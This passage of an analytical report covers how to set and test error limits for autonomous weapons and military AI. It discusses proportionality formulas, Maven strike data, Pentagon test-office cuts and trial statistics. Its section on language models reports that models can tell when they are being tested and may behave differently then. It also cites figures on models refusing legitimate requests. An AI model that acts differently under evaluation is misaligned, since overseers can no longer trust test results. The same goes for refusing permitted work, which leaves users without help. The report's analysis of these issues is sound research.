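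Haque (2012) argues in *Killing in the Fog of War* that a soldier must always reasonably believe that a target is a combatant, however valuable the target is, and needs more certainty as the danger from sparing the target falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. A reasonable belief that they are insurgents would justify attacking them only if they seemed about to attack substantially more people. If they posed no immediate threat, the soldier would have to be reasonably convinced. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the threshold should be a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on a soldier's beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems.

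Schmitt and Schauss do let the value of the target offset doubt. They would allow an attack when:

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight given to unintended harm to civilians if the target is misidentified, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. Suppose the attack would certainly kill the person, and that killing the right person would certainly achieve the effect. If p is the probability that the identification is correct, the test reduces to the cost-weighted rule for setting a detector's threshold:

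p > V_UH / (V_DE + V_UH)

If killing an enemy commander is worth four times as much as the harm from a mistake, p needs to exceed only 0.2. The attack could then go ahead at a p of 0.21, with a 79 percent chance of killing a civilian. Haque's minimum and the preponderance standard would both forbid it. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, and they accept that an attack cannot rest on speculation. But software applies formulas mechanically, so an engineer who used this one would need to add a minimum value for p.

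### Near certainty

In 2013, the Obama administration adopted a stricter policy for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. Commanders needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be injured or killed. In 2017, the Trump administration reportedly lowered the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but kept the one for civilian harm. Neither policy gave a percentage.

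Just Security notes that the presidential guidance also set no explicit standard for deciding that someone was a terrorist. Commanders could be nearly certain that a listed man was at home even though analysts had put him on the list by mistake. The rule against civilian deaths might cover this case, since being nearly certain that no civilian will die requires being nearly certain that the target isn't a civilian. A military that uses software to compile its target lists should say explicitly whether it must also be nearly certain that each person belongs on them.

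It is hard to tell how much difference these policies made. Marguiles (2025) reports in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that some American units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence, which let them bypass the usual limits. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) complained in *Double Standards* that scholars debated the 2013 policy using only descriptive trends in civilian casualties in Pakistan.

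### Whether an average can satisfy a duty owed in each attack

A low error rate across all attacks doesn't make any particular attack lawful. Suppose a drone made 1,000 attacks, of which 10 were false engagements. If one of the 950 attacks over open desert was a mistake, and nine of the 50 near towns were, the error rate was about 0.1 percent in the desert and 18 percent near towns. A commander near a town who relied on the overall rate of 1 percent would ignore the attack's location and greatly underestimate the risk of a false engagement.

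Even the 18 percent rate is only a starting point. If the video shows children climbing out of the vehicle, the commander must call off the attack, whatever the drone's record. A weapon with a poor record near towns may still be lawful against a trench that contains only soldiers.

Still, error rates are relevant to whether a commander acted reasonably. If a commander has no other information about a vehicle, the error rate for similar vehicles in similar places is about the best estimate of the chance of error. Ignoring a known rate of 18 percent would be strong evidence of carelessness. A limit for each set of conditions can therefore rule out bad uses of a weapon in advance, but commanders still have to judge each attack that the limit allows.

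Lawyers must also decide what counts as one attack by an autonomous weapon, which SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, links to legal compliance. A drone might strike 12 vehicles after a single launch. If its error rate is 1 percent per strike and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false engagement is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent. If the whole flight counts as one attack, the commander must be prepared to justify that 11 percent risk before launch.

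### Whose reliability to measure

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that it makes little sense to ask whether an autonomous weapon is reliable without saying who is using it, where and for what. Wood gives the example of a rifle, which jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest. A marine who keeps sand out of the rifle may still get better results in the desert than an untrained person would in a laboratory. Wood concludes that militaries should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, rather than comparing the machine directly with a person.

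Wood also discusses missiles that home on the strongest radio source in front of them. If a crew fires one where civilian transmitters are operating, it may predictably hit one of those instead of the intended target. Wood blames the crew, because the missile did what it was built to do. That may be fair to the engineers, but the attack is still a false engagement. A military that left it out of the error rate would underestimate the danger of giving the missile to similar crews.

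The argument also makes approval harder to obtain than Wood's critics might expect. If reliability depends on the crew, a trial with expert operators is weak evidence of how hurriedly trained conscripts would perform. The military would have to test ordinary crews in each type of setting and restrict the weapon to the combinations of crew and setting that passed.

Critics such as Human Rights Watch and the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey have argued since around 2010 that machines can't reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. The task can depend on reading intentions, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow has raised the problem of recognizing surrender. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, makes a similar argument about close combat. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts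 that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, but doesn't expect more data and computing power to solve the problem of judgment.

Russian drones struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, the drones were beyond their operators' control and used AI trained to target fuel canisters, which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and killed three civilians running for shelter. The immediate error was in navigation, but Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. A canister is a military objective only in some circumstances, and better image recognition wouldn't show whether those circumstances existed.

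Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that the critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly. The principle prohibits combatants from targeting civilians or attacking indiscriminately. On that reading, a weapon that can't recognize a civilian may still be lawful if its commander sends it somewhere with no civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) finds that militaries mostly use autonomous weapons in roughly this way, against missiles, radars and warships where civilians are absent, but it worries that militaries are loosening those limits. Wood seems right about weapons confined to such places, but the critics have the better case wherever civilians and fighters mix.

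### Making fewer mistakes than people

Suppose a military will make 1,000 attacks whether or not it adopts a new drone. Its current crews would make false engagements in 5 percent of them, and crews using the drone would do so in 2 percent, with no increase in missed engagements. Refusing the drone would mean 30 more attacks on the wrong people or objects, which the official who rejected it would have to justify. The duty to take precautions includes choosing the means of attack that best spares civilians, so a commander with access to the drone might be legally obliged to use it.

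This argument is strong if both groups face the same kinds of targets with the same time and information. The number of attacks must also stay the same, or the total number of mistakes could rise even as the error rate falls.

Beating the human error rate is also not enough to make an attack lawful. Soldiers defending themselves in the dark may make reasonable mistakes that would be unreasonable for someone controlling a drone from a safe distance. If those soldiers are wrong 20 percent of the time, a drone that is wrong 15 percent of the time is an improvement, but its commander could still be breaking the law by not waiting for a clearer picture. The human error rate is therefore better as a minimum standard for a new system than as the limit.

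### What is known about human error

There is little good data on how often people attack the wrong target. In one of the better studies, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. According to Just Security, one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, has found similar gaps in its death counts, including those in its *US Forces in Somalia*.

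| Campaign | What was counted | Official figure | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Iraq, 2016–17 | Share of strikes that killed civilians | Less than 1 in 150 | 1 in 5 |
| Iraq and Syria, war against Islamic State | Civilian deaths | 1,417 | At least 8,300 |
| Somalia since 2007 | Civilian deaths | 5 | 91 to 167 |

None of these figures is a rate of false engagements. Some of the civilians in northern Iraq died because they were near a lawful target, while others died because they were mistaken for fighters on the basis of outdated or faulty intelligence. A mistaken strike on an empty building would not appear in the figures. As far as the public record shows, nobody has a reliable figure for how often air crews hit the wrong target, so a company claiming that its drone does better would first have to measure the crews' error rate.

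No single multiplier can correct the official figures for undercounting, because the undercount varies too much. Airwars found that the United States had accepted 3 percent of the most conservative estimate of civilian harm in the battle for Deir Ezzor in Syria, but more than a third in Mosul, Iraq. A few attacks can also dominate a count. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) described an official report on the 2025 bombing of Yemen.

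US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Marguiles notes that RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, had already found that the American military lacked the means to track civilian harm over time.

Friendly fire is easier to count, because militaries know who their own soldiers are, but the data on how often crews fired are no better. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. That share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed relatively few Americans. Without the total number of times crews fired, the share doesn't show how often they fired at their own side.

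Ramos's own mistake shows that people can err even with good information. In August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still opposes letting it make the decision.

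### Objections to the comparison

Even if a drone had a lower error rate than people, one software flaw could affect every copy. Different crews tend to make different mistakes, although they share mistakes when they rely on the same faulty intelligence. The usual reply is that engineers can correct the whole fleet with one update, while each new crew has to learn from scratch. But an update helps only after someone notices the error, and a military that rarely investigates civilian deaths could take months to notice.

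Another objection is that cheaper, faster targeting leads to more attacks, and so possibly more mistakes in total. Supporters can reply that the extra attacks may shorten the war or replace more destructive ones, such as shelling. That is plausible in some wars, but showing it requires evidence about the war as a whole, not just the weapon's error rate.

Software can also lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis by Shabibi (2026) published by Airwars, reports that Project Maven's AI detected a vehicle that American observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly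 detected a vehicle, so a test of its detection accuracy would have counted this as a success.

Critics also worry that nobody will take responsibility for a machine's mistake. Ramos immediately told a commander that the decision to fire had been his own, but after a drone's mistake, the contractor could blame the commander, the commander could blame the testers, and the testers could blame the written requirements.

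But people often escape punishment for mistakes too. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes the American bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in 2015 and which officials called a mistake. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, including an aid worker. The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz but nobody over Kabul, and prosecuted no one for either strike. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so an honest mistake seldom leads to a conviction. A country remains responsible for its forces' unlawful attacks, whatever weapon those forces use. This problem predates AI, but AI could make it worse by spreading a decision among more people.

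### Somalia after Project Maven

In a November 2026 analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept, Shabibi tries to test whether AI made targeting more accurate in practice. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept article, gives the main figures.

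| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from more strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike.

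The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had not changed and the strikes were independent, chance alone would produce at least as large a gap between the two shares about a quarter of the time.

Looser rules could explain both the additional strikes and the higher rate of harm. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted the requirement for near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Donald Bolduc, a retired American general, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically", according to The Intercept (2019). The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. These changes came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes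 strikes under both strict and loose rules. Splitting the strikes into three periods, at March and December 2017, would give a better idea of how much the looser rules and Maven each mattered.

Even then, nobody outside the military could say which strikes used Maven, and the military may not know either. In a separate case in Iraq, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars (2026).

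The death counts are also uncertain. The two minimums total 104 civilian deaths in four years, but Airwars' own Somalia page gives a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007. The analysis probably included weaker reports or used revised figures. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' data can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, though its examples are more recent. Counting only civilians also leaves out one of the worst apparent mistakes of the earlier period, a September 2016 American strike that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

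A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures do not support that claim, but they are too confounded to show that Maven caused the additional deaths. The military could make future comparisons much more useful by recording, for every strike, whether software suggested the target and what investigators later found there.

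## Testing whether a system meets the limit

A drone that makes 100 attacks on a test range without a mistake could still have an error rate above 1 percent. A drone that errs in 2 percent of its attacks would pass this test about 13 percent of the time. The number of test attacks needed depends on the limit and on how much risk testers will accept of passing a system that exceeds it.

### Counting the trials

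If a drone's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes n attacks without a false engagement is (1 − p)^n. Testers often want a drone at the limit to pass by luck no more than 5 percent of the time, which they call 95 percent confidence. So:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

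For a limit p of 1 percent, the required number of attacks is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the drone needs 299 attacks without an error. For small limits, the required number is close to 3 divided by p.

| Limit on false engagements per attack | Error-free trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.005% | About 60,000 | 8 years |
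| 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 3 million | 410 years |

The 0.005 percent limit gives a 95 percent chance of no false engagements in a campaign of 1,000 attacks. The Pentagon's safety matrix rates a potentially lethal hazard as Medium if its probability is below one in a million. Live trials can't realistically show that a system meets either rate, so a military that sets such a limit has to rely partly on simulation and engineering arguments.

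By the same formula, a demonstration of ten successful attacks in a row shows only that the error rate is below about 26 percent. Yet the Pentagon's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9, rely heavily on demonstrations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI system could reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

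A test that permits no errors is hard on good systems. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, would pass the 299-trial test only 22 percent of the time. If testers permit one error, they need the smallest n for which:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a 1 percent limit, n rises from 299 to 473. A drone with a true error rate of 0.1 percent would pass the longer test 92 percent of the time and the shorter one 74 percent of the time. The extra 174 trials mostly reduce the risk of rejecting a good drone, which helps the contractor, and also the military if it needs the drone.

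Testers have to decide in advance how many errors and attempts to allow. If a contractor could repeat the 299-trial test until its drone passed, a drone with a 1 percent error rate would have a 40 percent chance of passing within 10 attempts.

A strict pass mark can also discourage teams from being honest about errors. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) argues that penalizing failures makes teams show fewer errors without making them better engineers. Wood was defending early testing, which is meant to find faults. A military can follow this advice by letting engineers fail without penalty during development, then running a separate test for approval.

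### How war breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the weapon's actual use and that the software stays the same.

Suppose testers film 10 trucks from 30 angles each and count 300 trials. Software that recognizes a truck from one angle will probably recognize it from the next, so the later trials add little. A standard correction is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

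Here m is the number of trials per truck and r is the correlation between results for the same truck. If r is 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as 19 independent trials, and 19 error-free trials show only that the error rate is below about 15 percent.

The number of possible operating conditions is a bigger problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces. Even a crude test plan with four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and jamming either on or off has 24 combinations. Showing that the system meets a 1 percent limit in each one would take 7,176 error-free trials in total. Testers can run fewer trials by covering every pair of conditions at least once,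 which is a good way to expose faults but doesn't give an error rate for each combination.

Weapons may also be used in places where they were never tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe, which might perform worse in the tropics or East Asia. Repeatedly adjusting the software at the European site could widen the gap by fitting it to that site. Troops also find new uses for weapons. American crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Those crews could judge whether the new technique was working, but an autonomous weapon put to a new use may have no operator watching closely enough to tell.

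Even a well-designed trial can miss rare civilian behaviour. Suppose a drone always mistakes farmers carrying irrigation pipes for a mortar crew, and one in 1,000 encounters involves such a group. A trial of 299 randomly chosen encounters would have a 74 percent chance of including no such group. Behaviour that was rare during testing can also become common. During an evacuation, for example, a drone might encounter little except long columns of civilian vehicles.

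Random trials measure how often software happens to meet something that fools it, but an enemy will look for such things and use them repeatedly. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a robot that engineers from DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, spent six days training to detect Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. More trials with Marines who walked normally would not have revealed the weakness. Testers need an opposing team with time to experiment, though a real enemy will have more time.

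Software updates weaken earlier evidence too, but testers don't always have to start again. A new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if the two versions disagree. Therefore:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases in which the versions disagree

Testers can compare the old and updated versions of a system on stored recordings without knowing the right answers. If the two versions agree on all 2,995 randomly chosen recordings, they probably disagree in fewer than 0.1 percent of similar cases. If a drone's error rate was already shown to be below 1 percent, the updated drone's rate would then be below 1.1 percent, at slightly lower confidence. This shortcut suits minor updates. An update meant to recognize a new kind of camouflage should change many answers, so it needs new trials.

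Some systems could keep learning after deployment, so any test result would describe the system only as it was when tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then avoid passable brown ground, and its operators might barely notice the change.

### What each kind of test can show

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing but leaves the methods to other documents, which divide the work into developmental testing, done while engineers are still changing the system, and operational testing, done in conditions like those of combat.

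Developmental testers mainly look for conditions that make a system fail. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends automated searches for unusual failures, attacks on the system by testers and deliberate attempts to trigger known faults. These methods can show that a drone fails in thick smoke or when a truck is partly hidden. Testers can't use them to estimate its error rate in use, because they chose difficult cases. A drone that fails 20 percent of such trials may be much better than one that fails 2 percent of easy ones.

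The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing. Developers train and tune their software on two sets of data and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set that the developers never see. It must contain no examples from the other three and must include unfamiliar ones. Keeping this set hidden makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the test. But they learn a little about the hidden data every time testers report a score, so the testers have to keep adding to it, as they are expected to under the manual.

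Operational testers also assess the crew and the system together. Their trials are usually the best evidence before combat, and they can support an estimate of the error rate for similar crews in similar conditions. The manual calls for "statistical significance" but sets no number of trials, so a program could test 30 attacks or 3,000.

Simulation makes large numbers affordable. A simulator could run three million attacks over a weekend, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people. The results are only as good as the simulator, though. A version of the rule for software updates applies here:

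real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + share of cases in which the simulator and reality disagree

Suppose testers stage 299 attacks both live and in the simulator, and the results always match. The simulator could still be wrong in up to about 1 percent of cases. Three million error-free simulated attacks would then support a limit of about 1 percent, not one in a million. Simulation is more useful for finding rare faults, which testers can then reproduce on a range.

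A military can also approve a weapon in stages. The guidebook lists task-based certification, which allows a system to be approved for one task before another. A navy might first allow a drone to attack warships in open water, then ships near a coast, and finally vehicles on land. But 299 error-free attacks at sea would be little evidence of how the drone would perform in a town. Each stage needs its own evidence, and the stages with the most civilians present usually need the most evidence.

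The manual requires plans for monitoring the system after release and criteria for when to test it again. Testers must also support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Monitoring is the only source of evidence from actual combat, but it depends on someone discovering the mistakes. If investigators discover only one in every five false engagements, 299 attacks with no known errors show only that the true rate is below about 5 percent.

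A think tank report by CNAS (2025) recommends revising performance measures as testing proceeds, because a technical score may not predict how useful a system is in operations. That makes sense during development, but if officials also change the approval measure after seeing the results, they can pick one that the weapon passes.

British practice relies more on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument can combine trials, simulation and design features, and should make weak assumptions easy to see, such as the assumption that simulated fog resembles real fog. The American guidebook now recommends similar arguments. A safety case can be persuasive but wrong, as the Nimrod disaster showed. Britain has no close equivalent of the Pentagon's test director, who reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

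### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The office oversees the services' operational testing and reports the results. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel.

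The Pentagon's testing office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official gave DefenseScoop a lower figure, 82 civilians. Hegseth also cut most of the office's contract staff, between 100 and 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

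The office then reduced the number of programs it oversaw from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. This was partly because of the staff cuts, but some programs had also completed their testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number of programs per authorized civilian position still rose from about two to nearly six.

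*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff reported having to cover more programs, including some outside their expertise. The end of one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The office's authorized civilian positions had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO, still barely a third of the original number. The auditors pointed to a risk of undocumented problems in new weapons, though Defense News noted that they had not confirmed a case of such a problem reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because the office has lost much of its staff and is the one best placed to document such problems.

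Many AI projects may never reach the office. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route for systems it wants to prototype or field within a few years. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the oversight list, according to a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. In the letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked him to reverse the cuts. They also cited a law passed after the cuts that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

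Public evidence has also become harder to find. On 30 July 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a Washington watchdog group. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. The files were still reachable on its website in mid-August, and POGO has posted its own copies. Since the reports were unclassified and already widely available, removing the links probably did little to keep them from foreign intelligence services.

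In NSPM-11, the president ordered standard testing methods by 3 October. The White House told the defence secretary to work on them through the director of the NSA, with review by the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The memorandum mentions ways to check that high-security AI systems meet requirements and to maintain them over time. It also called for a plan that included an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Standard methods would make results easier to compare between programs, but someone would still have to choose the error limit and run enough trials.

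### The case for fielding faster

In the Department of Defense order *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth blamed redundant work for slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. The pressure for speed has grown since then. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

A serious argument for fielding a system quickly is that test results go out of date. If the enemy changes its camouflage every two months, a year-long test will produce an accurate error rate for camouflage the enemy no longer uses. Early fielding also provides information that a test range can't. And delay can lead to deaths if the new system is better than what troops already have. If a drone would cut false engagements from 5 percent of attacks to 2 percent, and the military makes 100 attacks a month,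 each month of delay would mean three more false engagements.

The calculation reverses if the drone's true error rate is 8 percent, because each month of early use would then cause three additional false engagements. Anyone who argues for skipping the test is therefore assuming the result it is supposed to provide. Testers can detect large differences quickly. In two days, they could run 36 trials, which would rule out a rate of 8 percent at 95 percent confidence if the drone made no errors. A good drone might well make an error in those trials, so a sensible test would be somewhat longer and permit a few errors.

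Opponents of the cuts also stress the need for independent testers. The service that buys a weapon and the company that sells it both want it to pass, so Congress wanted a tester with no stake in the result. A smaller office doesn't necessarily make testing faster, since officials with more programs may take longer to review each one.

There are better ways to shorten the testing schedule than running fewer trials. One is to involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and get regular feedback from users. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely failed to require these practices. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five, but according to Warren and Norcross, it had not addressed any of them by August 2026. Another way, suggested by CNAS, is to adapt safety rules for test ranges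 to uncrewed systems, since a crash need not endanger a pilot.

### Language models in planning and targeting

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarize intelligence, draft plans and suggest targets. Anthropic, an American AI company, considers them too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but military staffs already use them for other work. These models are harder to test than a drone's image-recognition software because their answers can take almost any form.

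American test doctrine does not fully cover these models. The Department of Defense's operational testing manual excludes generative AI, which includes them, until suitable procedures mature. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that don't physically act. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI more broadly, but only for developmental testing. Yet NSPM-11 calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay."

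Testers must first decide what counts as one error. A plan to destroy a bridge might contain 40 factual statements about the bridge's location, its defenders and the houses nearby. If each statement has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the model's error rate is 1 percent per statement but about 33 percent per plan, counting a plan as wrong if it contains at least one mistake. Some mistakes also matter more than others, and one wrong statement about the houses could be worse than five about the bridge's construction.

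Often there is no agreed right answer either. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described an experiment in which AI software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans weren't fully workable. In a later Air Force experiment, evaluators judged 97 percent of the best software's solutions viable, compared with 48 percent of the human ones. These percentages measure evaluators' opinions of plans that were never tried against an enemy. The tools weren't necessarily language models, but grading a language model's plans raises the same problem. If experienced officers disagree about one plan in 10, their grades can't establish that a model is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

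Researchers have tried to get around this by counting specific actions. In the 90 simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones*, Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are mainly useful as evidence that the choice of model can change the number of errors nearly fourfold.

In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. This figure is alarming, but it isn't an error rate, because deciding whether a particular strike was a mistake requires a view of what a sensible leader would have done, and the game gave the models only its own rules and incentives.

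Models can also fail by refusing legitimate requests. EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military language models, tested 31 public models and three military ones in 2026 on legitimate requests written by American veterans. The worst model refused 98.2 percent of them, though the company has a commercial interest in this result. Refusing to tell a medic how to treat a blast wound is a serious failure, but training a model to refuse less could also make it more likely to help with an unlawful attack. A test should therefore include both lawful and unlawful requests and report a separate error rate for each.

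Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a language model's answer. In a 2024 study, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth asked five language models to respond to a simulated military crisis. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency than the randomness built into the models. Testers should therefore try several wordings of each scenario, but a test of 300 scenarios with 10 wordings each is closer to 300 independent trials than to 3,000.

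Perhaps the most troubling problem is that a model may recognize when it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and people scored 0.92. Anthropic reported that in about 13 percent of transcripts from one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A war game with invented countries and unusually tidy intelligence reports could be particularly easy to recognize as a test.

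A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can have a higher error rate in use than in testing. Suppose it recognizes 80 percent of tests and makes no errors in them, but is wrong 5 percent of the time otherwise. Testers would measure an error rate of 1 percent, while users would experience one of 5 percent. More trials of the same kind would only make the 1 percent estimate more precise.

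A headquarters could reduce the problem by running a model alongside its staff for several months without acting on its output. Investigators could then compare the model's recommendations with the staff's decisions and with what turned out to be true. Because the model would receive real messages, it would be less likely to behave as if it were being tested. But peacetime messages would still differ from wartime ones, which contradict each other and may include false reports planted by the enemy.

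## Measuring how many errors a human reviewer stops

A targeting aid that is wrong too often to act alone may still be usable if people stop most of its mistakes. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they stop. As a share of all recommendations, the errors that get past them are:

surviving error rate = system error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 5 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers stop 80 percent of those, the error rate after review is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent. To meet a limit of 0.1 percent with the same system, reviewers would have to stop 98 percent of the errors.

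Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. Suppose they reject 10 percent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. The reviewers stop 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the correct ones, and approve the other 865, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate per approved attack is about 1.2 percent, slightly higher than the 1 percent per recommendation.

The review stops 40 false engagements but causes 95 missed ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how officials weigh the two kinds of error. If a false engagement is nine times as bad as a missed one, stopping 40 prevents as much harm as 360 missed engagements would cause, and the review causes only 95. If a missed engagement is nine times as bad as a false one, as it might be for a ship under missile attack, the 95 missed engagements do as much harm as 855 false ones, and the review prevents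 only 40. A catch rate means little without the number of missed engagements the review causes, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Rejecting a correct output can also cause a false engagement. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had given the crew correct information about the plane, but they rejected it under extreme stress.

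### Mistakes that reviewers share with the system

Testers have to measure the share of the system's own mistakes that reviewers catch. Suppose a system that combines drone video with phone records makes 50 wrong recommendations. Ten are glitches, such as labelling a tree as a truck, and 40 concern phones that militants have passed on to relatives. Reviewers who look at the video might stop nine of the ten glitches. But if their own files still list the phones as belonging to militants, they might stop only four of the 40 phone errors.

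The catch rate is then 13 out of 50, or 26 percent. If the 50 mistakes came from 1,000 recommendations, the surviving error rate is 3.7 percent. A headquarters that tested its reviewers only on mislabelled trees would have measured a catch rate of 90 percent and expected a surviving error rate of 0.5 percent.

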